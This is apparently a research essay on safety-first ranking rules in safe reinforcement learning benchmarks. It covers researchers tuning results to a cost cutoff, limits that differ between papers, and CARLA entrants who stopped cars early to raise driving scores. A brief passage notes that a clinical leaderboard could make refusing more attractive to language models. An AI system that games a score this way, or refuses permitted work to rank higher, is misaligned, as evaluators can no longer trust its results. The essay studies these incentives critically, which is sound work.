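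The size of a tier depends partly on the confidence level. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 models to 29 if the ranges must cover 99% of the samples instead of 80%. The method also accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for differences between repeated runs of the same model.

A safe reinforcement learning benchmark could resample seeds and reapply the safety cutoff each time. Under a normal approximation for PointButton1 that treats return and cost as independent, the PID version would win about 52% of the time and the fixed multiplier about 47%. The two methods therefore belong in the same tier, although the published ranking has a single winner.

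The pass mark also creates a winner's curse in reported costs. If the PID version's true mean cost were exactly 25, it would pass only when its measured cost was low by chance. With a standard error of 2.65, its measured cost in those cases would average about 22.9, so readers would think its true mean was below the limit when it was exactly at the limit.

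## Tuning to the cutoff

When a method's true cost lies at the limit, each new set of seeds has about an even chance of passing, and nothing stops a researcher from trying another set. Suppose a results table lists a new method with a cost of 24.9 under a limit of 25. The algorithm may have settled at the limit, as a Lagrangian method should, and the researcher reported the only result there was. The researcher may instead have tried several settings, stopping points or sets of seeds and reported one that passed, or may have chosen the limit or the list of tasks after seeing where the method would pass.

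Tuning to the cutoff happens when a person selects results, limits or tasks because the method passes with them. An algorithm that settles at a binding limit is different, because its designers intended it to do that. A researcher can tune to the cutoff without dishonesty or intent, by fixing bugs and adjusting settings while the method fails and stopping once it passes.

Rerunning the method with new seeds can distinguish some of these cases. If the algorithm settled at the limit and the researcher reported everything, some costs should be above the limit and some below it, in both the published results and the reruns. If the researcher selected results, the published costs are within the limit but many reruns exceed it. If the researcher selected the limit, the reruns also stay within it, and the problem shows up only when somebody tries a different limit.

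### Where effort pays

To see what the rule rewards, suppose a researcher's payoff is the method's return if its measured cost is within the limit, and zero otherwise. The table uses a limit of 25, a standard error of 1 and the pass probability derived earlier.

| Change in true mean cost | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 28 to 27 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
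| 25.5 to 24.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 23 to 22 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 20 to 10 | 100% | 100% |

Halving a cost of 100 prevents far more harm than any other change in the table but does not raise the chance of passing. Removing one unit of cost at the limit more than doubles that chance.

Lowering cost usually also lowers return. Write $R(\mu)$ for the return at a true mean cost of $\mu$, $s$ for the standard error and $z=(d-\mu)/s$ for the slack in standard errors. The expected payoff is $V(\mu)=R(\mu)\,\Phi(z)$, and a small reduction in cost changes it at the rate

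$$-V'(\mu)=R(\mu)\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{s}-R'(\mu)\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The first term is the gain from a likelier pass, and the second is the return given up.

Far above the limit, both terms are close to zero, so gradual progress brings almost no benefit. The researcher has to find a change big enough to reach the limit or give up on the task. Well below the limit, only the loss of return remains, so the researcher does better by letting the cost rise. The first term is largest near the limit. Researchers therefore put their effort into moving methods to slightly below the limit, including methods that started out much safer.

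The best margin depends on the noise and on how fast return falls as the cost target drops. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian lost 29% of its return on PointButton1 when Spoor and colleagues trained it for a limit of 10 instead of 25. If return falls linearly between those two results, the model's best target is a cost of about 20.5, which gives up about 14% of the return for a 96% chance of passing.

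A researcher who is willing to select can do better without any margin. If each of $k$ independent settings has an even chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-2^{-k}$, which is 97% for five settings. Taking the return at the limit as 1, the expected payoffs are:

- 0.50 for aiming at the limit and reporting whatever happens;
- 0.82 for aiming at 20.5 and reporting whatever happens;
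- 0.97 for aiming at the limit five times and reporting a pass.

Selection also takes less time than it used to. In the CRAX experiments, one PPO run of 500 million steps on the robot-arm task took 13 minutes on a single graphics processor. At that speed, five sets of ten runs would take about eleven hours. Researchers could also choose among many stopping points within a single run, because the software logs return and cost every million steps. Tomilin and colleagues avoid that choice by always reporting the final policy.

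The model leaves out a lot. Readers can see the reported costs, reviewers may admire a large reduction in cost that still misses the cutoff, and most researchers care about more than their rank. The incentive follows from arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether people act on it. The best evidence on that comes from cutoffs in schools, journals and driving.

### What the CRAX sweeps show

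To judge whether published results look selected, we need unselected results to compare them with. CRAX provides some, because Tomilin and colleagues varied the methods' settings one at a time and reported every result.

One of their sweeps covered the general training settings of PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, with three seeds per result. On the easiest levels of Point Goal and Point Push, it produced 84 results. Of these, 82 had a cost within 1.5 of the limit of 25, and 69 had a cost within 0.5. The cost was below 25 in 42 results and above 25 in 26. The other 16 are listed as 25.0, so whether they met the limit depends on digits that the tables don't show.

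An even chance of passing is therefore a reasonable assumption overall, but not for every method. None of PPOLag's 11 results on Point Goal was above 25.0, while nine of P3O's 11 results on Point Push were.

The returns varied much more than the costs. One influential setting was the clip, which limits how much PPO can change an action's probability in one update. The standard value of 0.3 came from software tuned for unconstrained walking and running. The table shows the returns on Point Push, with costs in brackets, when Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip.

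| Method | Return at clip 0.3 | Return at clip 0.2 | Return at clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPOPID | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |

Lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 more than doubled every method's return and more than tripled PPOLag's, while no method's cost changed by more than 0.6. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, had a return of 50.3 at a cost of 24.2 with its standard settings. It would rank above all three methods at a clip of 0.3 but below PPOLag at 0.1.

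This is evidence that researchers who start from the standard settings can gain far more by training the robot properly than by lowering the cost a few tenths to meet the cutoff. The algorithm already holds the cost near the limit. The more serious risk at this stage is that researchers adjust the general settings for their own method but leave competing methods on the defaults. Liu and colleagues describe a related problem with the early Safety Gym software, whose poor implementations of methods such as CPO led many later papers to report weak results for those methods.

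The cutoff becomes important once everyone has tuned well. At a clip of 0.1, the three returns are within about 1% of each other, so the winner depends only on which methods pass. PPOLag passes with a cost of 24.9, while PPOPID fails at 25.1 and P3O at 25.9. At a clip of 0.2, only PPOPID passes. Nothing suggests that the clip caused these reversals, since the cost differences are small and follow no clear pattern. A researcher who proposed PPOPID could report the result at 0.2 and truthfully say that the method passed.

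A researcher tuning P3O would have a harder time. The only one of its 11 settings with a cost clearly below 25 had a return of 9.8. In a second sweep, over safety-specific settings, making P3O's penalty grow faster reduced its cost from 25.3 to 22.5, but its return fell from 47.9 to 28.8. Choosing that setting in order to pass would be more defensible, because the policy does become safer. If the researcher discloses the change and the result holds with new seeds, the only objection is that the rule rewards giving up so much return to remove the 0.3 of cost above the cutoff.

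When a method starts far above the cost limit, tuning it to comply can eliminate its return. On Point Goal, PPOSauté had a return of 34.6 and a cost of 93.6 with its standard settings. Raising the discount factor for its remaining safety budget from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the cost to 0.2 and the return to −0.6. The safety-first rule ranks the second version higher, even though its robot achieves nothing.

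Tuning that brings a method under the limit can also raise its return. On the robot-arm task, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all exceeded the limit at a clip of 0.3. At 0.1, all three passed, and their returns were roughly two to four times as high. A researcher who lowered the clip after seeing these failures would have improved both safety and return, so changing a setting after a failed result doesn't by itself show that someone was tuning to the cutoff.

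### Limits that differ between papers

Researchers who don't select results can still choose the limit, and limits vary considerably across papers that use the DSRL recordings. DSRL's own limits go up to 80 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 40 elsewhere. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 for its main results and 40 for additional ones. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 elsewhere. Limits for the same task can thus differ by a factor of eight.

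All three papers tested CDT. The table shows CDT's cost, as a multiple of the limit, on the five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks that the papers share. The averages come from Liu and colleagues, the results at limits of 20 and 40 from Wachi and colleagues, and those at a limit of 5 from Keswani and colleagues.

| Task | Average over 10, 20 and 40 | Limit 40 | Limit 20 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
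| Drone Circle | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| Drone Run | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Ant Run | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.88 |
| Ant Circle | 1.78 | 0.79 | 2.23 | 7.44 |

CDT passes four of the five tasks on the averages. At individual limits, it passes four at 40, three at 20 and one at 5. These counts treat a cost of exactly 1.00 as a pass, as Wachi and colleagues do. Separate training runs explain part of the variation, but not the difference between 20 and 40. CDT takes the desired cost as an input, so Wachi and colleagues used the same trained policies for both limits and changed only the targets.

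A looser limit doesn't always make CDT more likely to pass. On Ant Run, it met the limit of 20 but exceeded the limit of 40. On Ant Circle, its actual cost fell from about 45 under the limit of 20 to about 32 under the limit of 40. Wachi and colleagues show that CDT's actual costs are often above or below its targets. A researcher who wanted CDT to pass, or to fail, could therefore choose a limit that gave that result on either task.

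There are good reasons for the limits in all three papers. Liu and colleagues were testing adaptability. Wachi and colleagues designed their method, PLS, to serve many limits with one policy, so testing two limits makes sense, and they published both sets of results. PLS starts from a trained CDT policy and cautiously adjusts its targets through trials in the environment. It passed every task at both limits. Keswani and colleagues took their limits from a 2024 paper on one of the methods they compared, which keeps the results comparable. Low limits also suit their method, FOCAL, which is designed to keep the robot in states where it can avoid any violations.

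Episode length is another legitimate reason to vary the limit. An Ant Run episode lasts 200 steps, while episodes on the speed-limit tasks last 1,000. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 20 allows the robot to be unsafe for 10% of an Ant Run episode but only 2% of a speed-limit episode. The same limit is therefore five times stricter on the speed-limit tasks.

Researchers have similar leeway in choosing tasks. Of DSRL's 38 tasks, Keswani and colleagues used 26 and Wachi and colleagues used nine. Those nine include none of the 16 Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, and Liu and colleagues found that CDT exceeded the limit on 12 of those 16. The omission may have an innocent explanation, since the safety guarantee for PLS assumes that actions have nearly predictable results, and Liu and colleagues found that CDT struggled on complex tasks with a lot of randomness. Still, passing every task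 means less when the list leaves out the tasks on which the underlying method usually fails.

Nothing in these papers shows that anyone chose a limit or a task to get a particular verdict, but the tables would look the same if someone had. A benchmark can remove most of this doubt by fixing the limits and the task list before researchers submit results. Requiring one group of settings for all tasks, as Keswani and colleagues did for FOCAL, would also help because it prevents researchers from searching for a pass on each task separately.

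### A test for selected results

Selection should leave traces in published costs. A researcher could look for them by collecting costs from many papers, dividing each by its limit, and counting how many ratios fall just above and just below 1.

The telling sign of tuning to the cutoff would be a shortage of results with ratios just above 1. A cluster around 1 would not be enough, because Lagrangian methods are supposed to end there. The CRAX sweeps produced such a cluster even though Tomilin and colleagues reported every result.

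The hard part is deciding what counts as a shortage of results just above the limit. An even split is the wrong baseline, because unselected results can be lopsided too. In the CRAX sweeps, 38% of the near-limit results were above the limit, leaving out the 16 costs printed as 25.0. Under a test that assumed an even split, this would come close to counting as evidence that Tomilin and colleagues hid failures. The balance also depends on the method and task, as PPOLag's results on Point Goal and P3O's on Point Push show.

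Independent reruns would give a fairer comparison. Other researchers would train the same methods on the same tasks, with the published settings and new seeds, and report every result. Suppose a share $a$ of the near-limit reruns is above the limit. If researchers had left out a fraction $q$ of such failures and published everything else, the share above the limit in the literature would be

$$\frac{a(1-q)}{1-aq}.$$

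With $a=0.38$ and half of the failures missing, the published share would be about 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 38% to 24% at the 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 150 near-limit results in each group. The actual number needed would be higher, because results from the same paper aren't independent.

Rerunning with the published settings protects researchers who deliberately leave a margin. If they trained for a limit of 23 and said so, their results would mostly fall below 25, but so would the reruns. Only results that passed by luck would tend to exceed 25 when rerun.

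Some published numbers wouldn't be usable. DSRL's averages over three limits can't show whether a method was close to any one of them. Costs rounded to exactly the limit would need more decimal places. The sample would also have to include appendices, where researchers may put results they left out of the main table.

The older methods that a paper compares with its new one can serve as a partial control group, because researchers have a reason to want the new method to pass but little reason to want the same for the others. A shortage of results just above 1 for new methods, with none for older ones, would point towards selection. This control is weaker than a rerun because the two groups may handle cost differently. FOCAL, for example, had a cost of zero on many tasks, and its results there could not reveal selection at the limit.

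Rerunning a method at its published limit can't show whether the researcher chose that limit because the method passed. Checking this requires reruns at other limits, such as half and double the published one, with the method retrained or given a new target each time. If a method passes at 20 but fails at 10 and 40, it may have a real weakness at both of those limits, or the researcher may have chosen 20 selectively. The verdicts from a single paper can't distinguish these explanations. But if this kind of selection were common, methods across many papers would pass more often at the limits their own researchers chose than at neighbouring ones, and the gap would be larger than for older methods in the same tables.

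## How people have responded to cutoffs and safety gates elsewhere

Economists have measured how people respond to long-standing cutoffs in schools and economics journals. In driving research, competitors have published accounts of their own responses.

### Pupils near the proficiency mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that came into force in 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" test score. A school benefited when a pupil moved from just below that score to just above it, but not when a pupil made a larger gain and stayed below it.

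In their 2010 article "Left Behind by Design", Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied the effect in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002 with those who took it in 2001, when much less depended on the result. They used both groups' third-grade scores to compare pupils who had started at similar levels. After the law, pupils in the middle of the range scored higher in reading and maths. The lowest-scoring pupils did not, and the evidence for the highest-scoring pupils was mixed. They found a similar pattern after a 1996 reform in Chicago. They concluded that the level of the pass mark determines which pupils get teachers' time, though they inferred this from the scores and did not observe lessons.

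Researchers who maximised their expected payoff would produce the same pattern in benchmarks. But in Chicago, scores rose for whole groups of pupils, and nobody had selected the pupils who scored well by luck. The equivalent in a benchmark would be real safety improvements in methods that were already close to passing. The study therefore gives more support to the worry that a cutoff misdirects effort than to the worry that researchers select results. The pressure was also greater in Chicago, where a school with poor results faced sanctions, whereas a researcher whose method fails a benchmark only has a less impressive table.

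### Test statistics near the 5% threshold

The main concern in research publishing is the selection of results. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Significant results are easier to publish, and researchers can often get them by changing the sample or control variables.

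For *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. The distribution of p-values had two humps, with too few values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. A preference for significant results among the journals could explain only part of this pattern. They estimated that the surplus made up 10% to 20% of the narrowly significant results, and interpreted it as a sign that researchers had chosen specifications that crossed the significance threshold.

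In 2020, Brodeur published a second study with Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes, which compared research methods. It found the most evidence of selection in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for estimating cause and effect without an experiment. Difference-in-differences studies, which compare how two groups change over time, came next, and randomised trials showed less evidence of it.

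Part of this result depended on rounding. Suppose an article prints an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. The ratio is 2, just past the 1.96 needed for significance, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Rounding alone can therefore create a cluster of results just past the threshold. When Kranz and Pütz corrected for this in *Methods Matter* (2022), the evidence of selection at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies but remained for instrumental variables. In their reply, *Methods matter* (2022), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes called the result that had failed to replicate their "shakiest finding".

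Marginal Revolution's *Which economic methods are in practice statistically more honest than others?* (2020) quotes a critic who argued that a literature with more bunching just past 0.05 isn't necessarily less trustworthy. That narrow claim seems right, since bunching measures one kind of selection and a literature can be unreliable in other ways.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have similar choices, but the 10% to 20% figure doesn't apply to them. Economists can rerun a regression in seconds, so searching for a passing result is much faster for them than for someone who has to retrain a robot ten times. Bunching is also stronger evidence of such searching in economics, because no statistical procedure is designed to produce a p-value of 0.05, while Lagrangian methods are designed to bring the cost to its limit. The rounding dispute does apply to safe reinforcement learning,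 because benchmark tables often print costs to one decimal place.

### How CARLA entrants learned to stop early

The closest evidence comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Entrants submit a driving program, and the organisers run it on secret routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the main score for a route as

$$\text{driving score}=R\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

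where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed and $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The coefficient $p_j$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores $100\times0.6\times0.6=36$.

There is no pass mark here. It is a multiplied score, like the one in the Point Goal example, and each new infraction removes a fixed share of whatever score remains. On a long route, the penalties can shrink the score faster than extra distance raises it. Write $q$ for the average factor by which penalties multiply the score per kilometre, and $L$ for the length of the route. After $x$ kilometres, the expected score is roughly

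$$100\,\frac{x}{L}\,q^{x},$$

which is highest at $x=1/\ln(1/q)$. If that distance is shorter than the route, the car does better by stopping.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated when to stop for their entry in the 2024 CARLA challenge. On a route of about 10.3 km, stopping early raises the score whenever $q$ is below 0.907, which corresponds to about two vehicle collisions over the whole route. They estimated $q$ at 0.43 for their model, so the best stopping distance was 1.18 km. Since this was only an estimate, they set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

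They also measured the effect on 20 public validation routes, which average 12.4 km in length. The table gives the averages for two versions of their model. The infraction score is the product of the penalties, so a higher score is better.

| Training data | Stops early? | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test town | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
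| Includes the test town | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Excludes the test town | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Excludes the test town | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by about 5.3 in one case and 3.5 in the other, although the cars drove no better. Zimmerlin and colleagues came first on one of the challenge's two tracks and second on the other.

The team that beat them on the second track, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), did the same thing in *CarLLaVA*. They had no access to the secret routes, so they used official leaderboard scores to compare stopping distances. The score was 3.93 when the car stopped after 1,300 metres, 4.49 after 1,800, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400. The car stopped only when it was driving straight, because other vehicles might have crashed into it in the middle of a junction.

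Some of the apparent precision in this tuning was luck. When Renz and colleagues later submitted the 2,100-metre version three times, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3, an average of about 5.9. The 2,400-metre version scored 6.3, 6.3 and 4.8, an average of about 5.8. The published score of 6.87 was therefore probably lucky, but the 5.9 average is still above the 5.18 that Zimmerlin and colleagues scored on that track.

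It is less clear how many other entrants stopped deliberately. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that no good entry completed more than 18.1% of the routes on average, and infer that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. A low completion rate could also mean that the cars got stuck. But CARLA's organisers similarly wrote that participants had worked out over time that finishing the route was not the best way to get a high score, and were instead trying to find "the best possible moment to stop".

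This is strong evidence that competitors will study a safety-related score and change a system's behaviour to suit it. CARLA had no cost limit, so it doesn't show that competitors would cluster around one. It also had a public ranking and a winner, which made it more competitive than most safe reinforcement learning research. But CARLA's organisers ran every test, while safe reinforcement learning researchers usually run their own, which gives them more room to select results.

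### What the organisers changed

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre, so that a car with a steady infraction rate would gain in proportion to distance. The organisers chose a different remedy. From March 2025, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced the product of penalties with

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. To compare the formulas, imagine a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route and commits no other infractions.

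| Distance before stopping | Score under the old formula | Score under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the old formula, the car scores highest by stopping after about 2 km. Under the new one, it scores highest by continuing, even though the last 5 km add only 1.4 points and involve five more collisions. Most people would want a real car with that record to stop. The organisers wanted entrants to work on completing the route, and the new formula is better for that purpose, but it achieves this by making later collisions lower the score only slightly.

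It doesn't entirely remove the incentive to stop early either. A car that has driven half the route without an infraction has a score of 50. If it then hits two pedestrians on the way to the finish, its score falls to 33. A program that could predict that the rest of the route was much harder would still score higher by stopping.

At least one later team has abandoned early stopping. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the old formula as flawed and tests its cars under the new one. The baseline, a model from the same family as Zimmerlin and colleagues' entry, completed 39% of the validation routes and had 1.65 collisions per kilometre. One unsuccessful variant completed only 36% and had 1.87 collisions per kilometre. But its infraction score was slightly better, 0.187 against 0.182, probably in part because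 it drove a shorter distance and so had less opportunity to commit infractions. The overall driving scores were almost the same.

### Gates in other driving benchmarks

Shorter routes weaken the incentive to stop without any change to the formula. Bench2Drive, another benchmark built on CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one dangerous situation in each. Under the old formula, a car would benefit from stopping there only if it averaged about two vehicle collisions per route, or 13 per kilometre. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate that counts a route only if its driving score is perfect. This is a true safety gate, since either one missed stop sign or one injured pedestrian is enough to fail a route. Zimmerlin and colleagues' model had a driving score of 84 and a success rate of 67%.

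nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks based on recordings of real traffic, combine a gate with a graded score. In both, a collision with another road user that is the car's fault reduces the score for that scene to zero, as does leaving the drivable area. If the car passes the gates, its score is a weighted average of progress, distance in time from a collision, comfort and, in nuPlan, obeying the speed limit.

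nuPlan and NAVSIM treat inactivity differently. nuPlan has an additional gate that gives zero to a car that makes less than a fifth of the human driver's progress. NAVSIM counts progress only in the average, with a weight of 5 out of 12, so a car that stayed still could keep up to 58% of the score. Under nuPlan's gate, stopping early can still score higher than driving on. A car that stopped after just over a fifth of the distance and was otherwise perfect would keep about 75% of the score. That is more than the expected score for driving on with a more than 25% chance of a collision, even if the driving was otherwise perfect. These figures follow from the scoring formulas and don't show whether entrants have exploited them.

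### Language models under safety rules

Benchmarks for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software, use similar gates. ST-WebAgentBench, which Ido Levy and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2024, tests agents on business websites. Each task comes with policies, such as asking the user before deleting something. The main measure, completion under policy, is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without breaking any policy. Averaged across the three agents tested, this rate was less than two thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

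The gate applies to each task separately, much like the safe reward that Wagner and colleagues used for single episodes. An agent that breaks a policy on one task out of a hundred loses at most one point, so its overall rank doesn't depend on a single cutoff. Within a task, though, five violations lower the score no more than one does. Doing nothing helps under the safety-first rule but not here, because an agent that refuses a task gets zero, the same as one that finishes it and breaks a policy.

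#### A clinical leaderboard that overrides preference

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) applied a safety rule to a ranking of language models by clinicians. The clinicians compared pairs of answers to medical questions without knowing which models had written them. They picked the better answer and rated each from −2 to +2 on qualities including harmlessness and accuracy. The full dataset has 26,804 comparisons. Bradley–Terry, a standard statistical method, estimates each language model's strength from such votes.

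The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness (a rating of −1 or −2) in 18.0% of its ratings. The failure rate was 7.2% for the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 5.0% for the third, DeepSeek-Chat. Elhassan and colleagues therefore built an adjusted ranking. They reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the ranking model. They report that this materially changed the order, with several more conservative models moving up.

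Relatively few votes can have changed, since at most about 6% would have been reversed in the roughly 5,200 comparisons with detailed ratings. The preferred answer was the less harmless one in 4.0% of these comparisons and the less accurate one in 2.1%. But a small change can reorder models that are close together, and based on their strengths, the top model would be expected to beat the second only 52% of the time.

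The paper's claim that preference is a "poor proxy" for safety seems too strong given the same data. The preferred answer was more harmless in 54% of comparisons and tied in 42%, so when the ratings differed, clinicians chose the more harmless answer about 93% of the time. The models were not all given the same tasks, which may partly explain why some preferred models had high failure rates.

The override resembles the safety-first rule because preference can never outweigh a safety difference. But it has no pass mark, so an answer gets credit for being safer at any level of safety. Oddly, the override as described also reverses the vote when the preferred answer is less harmful but slightly less accurate, so the more harmful answer wins.

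Refusals had little influence on this leaderboard. On longer cases, the rate of harmlessness failures rose from 22% to 37%, while the refusal rate stayed at about 1.5%. Refusing or referring the patient elsewhere explained almost none of the variation in clinicians' preferences, though such answers were too rare for this to be a good test. Refusal might become more attractive if developers trained for the adjusted ranking, because a refusal that a clinician rated as less harmful than a real answer would win the comparison even if the clinician preferred the answer.

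Scoring rules can also change how AI systems rank when safety isn't involved. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined eight systems that appear on two leaderboards for making software run faster. The leaderboards ordered nine of the 28 pairs of systems differently. On one leaderboard, each system's ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score, and capping the penalty for bad results changed the rank of six systems.

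### Changed behaviour and changed rankings

Only the first three cases are evidence that people changed their behavior. In Chicago and in economics, researchers inferred the change from patterns in scores and p-values. The CARLA entrants described their own change and reported results with and without it. The clinical and coding studies rescored existing systems, so they could show only that the ranking changed. The ST-WebAgentBench results show that a gate lowers scores, and the Bench2Drive results show that a gate is harder to do well on than a graded score, but neither shows how developers respond.

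## Which methods the rule favours

PPOLag met the cost limit more often than any other method in CRAX, on 23 of 24 combinations of task and level. It won twice, as often as PPO, which ignores cost. Results like this support the charge that the safety-first rule favours some kinds of method over others.

In this section, a rule favours a method if it ranks the method higher than another defensible rule would, for reasons unrelated to how well the method would serve its users. A high rank alone doesn't show favouritism, because every ranking puts something first. The safety-first rule also helps methods that control cost, but we don't count that as favouritism because it is the rule's purpose.

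### Counting wins in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues compared eight methods in 24 contests, one for each of eight tasks at each of three levels. The table gives each method's wins and the share of contests in which it met the limit. The last column is an alternative summary, calculated from their results, that gives each method's average rank under Deb's rules. Under these rules, methods over the limit rank below those that meet it, and the method with the largest violation ranks last.

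| Method | Wins | Contests within the limit | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 3.1 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 3.9 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 4.3 |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% | 3.0 |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 7.0 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 3.6 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 6.0 |

PPOLag and PPO are level on wins, but PPOLag has the best average place and PPO the worst. PPOLag came second six times and third eight times, and a count of first places gives no credit for either. (Its lead over P3O is too small to mean much, given the noise in these results.)

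PPO could win because it met the cost limit in three contests. Its cost was 21.8 on the middle level of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazards, and 20.2 on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, the low-ceiling task. In both cases the safety check didn't exclude PPO, and it won with the highest return. Tomilin and colleagues say the limit isn't binding on the easiest levels of these two tasks. That may be slightly too strong for Humanoid Height, because SAC, another unconstrained method, exceeded the limit there. PPO's cost shows only that the policy it learned met the limit.

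PPO did much better than PPOLag on Humanoid Height, with a return of 5,230 against 2,793. This is odd because PPOLag's multiplier starts at zero and should stay there if the cost never exceeds the limit, which would make PPOLag behave like PPO. The cause may again be the per-step limit that the software uses in training, which is stricter than a total of 25 when episodes end early.

Leaving out the three contests in which PPO met the limit would remove both of PPO's wins and one of P3O's. This correction seems sensible because a contest that an unconstrained method can pass is a weak test of how well the others handle constraints.

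The other reason for the tie is that failures never reduce the count. PPO exceeded the limit in 21 contests, with costs of up to 1,245. P3O exceeded it in seven, with costs of up to 29.0. For both methods, the only penalty was losing the chance to win those contests.

A method can also win with almost no return. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. P3O won with a return of 0.1, ahead of four passing methods with 0.0, while PPO earned 15.6 by breaking the limit. P3O's win counts as much as FOCOPS's win on the hardest level of Point Push, where FOCOPS earned about seven times the return of the next passing method.

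A method's number of wins also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. If Tomilin and colleagues had left out FOCOPS and CRPO, PPOLag would have five wins instead of two, with the same returns and costs.

### One verdict for the whole suite

CRAX applies the rule to each task separately and then counts the wins. A benchmark could instead require a method to be safe on all eight tasks at a level before comparing returns. PPOPID would then win the easiest level and PPOLag the other two, because each was the only method to pass every task at those levels. Under CRAX's count, neither won any tasks at the levels where it was the only fully safe method. If a method had to be safe on all eight tasks at all three levels, no method would qualify. PPOLag came closest, exceeding the limit in one of the 24 cases, by 0.3.

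Averaging cost over tasks, as DSRL does, gives yet another result. Five methods have an average cost below 25: PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO. P3O has the highest average return of the five, at 67% of PPO's, followed by FOCOPS at 57%. PPOLag has 45%. So P3O's lead doesn't come only from counting wins, though it does depend on letting low costs on some tasks offset violations on others.

Someone choosing a method for one task should look at the results for that task and ignore the totals. A company that wanted to train many different robots with one method and couldn't check each robot carefully would have more reason to require safety across the suite. It would probably choose PPOLag, even though P3O ranks higher by CRAX's win count.

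PPOLag's return was often low, which the safety percentages don't show. On the hardest level of Point Push, it earned 5.8, while FOCOPS earned 40.8. But nine of FOCOPS's 20 passes came from three locomotion tasks on which it earned at most 11% of PPO's return, so ranking by the share of safe tasks would favour methods that fail to learn.

PPOPID did better in an earlier benchmark. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested six of the same methods on tasks built from the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only images. It called PPOPID "arguably the most effective" because the method consistently met the limits and most often outperformed the others. In CRAX, PPOPID has one win. It failed five contests, each by 1.5 or less, but would not have won any of them by passing, because another passing method had a higher return each time. The verdicts differ partly because the tasks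 differ, and partly because counting wins in CRAX ignores the consistency that *HASARD* took into account.

The cutoff also produced an odd winner in HASARD, in a task where the agent fires rockets at enemies and must avoid hitting bystanders. On the middle level, PPOPID and P3O both had returns of about 27 and costs of 5.12, just over a limit that appears to be 5. HASARD instead highlights PPOSauté, which had a cost of 3.21 and a return of 6.37.

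### Methods that leave cost unused

The rule gives no credit for staying further below the cost limit, so it should favour methods that use their whole allowance over more cautious ones. For example, SACLag had costs of only 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks but would still rank below PPOLag, which used most of the allowance and earned more return. On two other tasks, SACLag also met the limit and earned more return than PPOLag, most clearly on Humanoid Height (4,988 against 2,719), but its rank there would again depend only on return.

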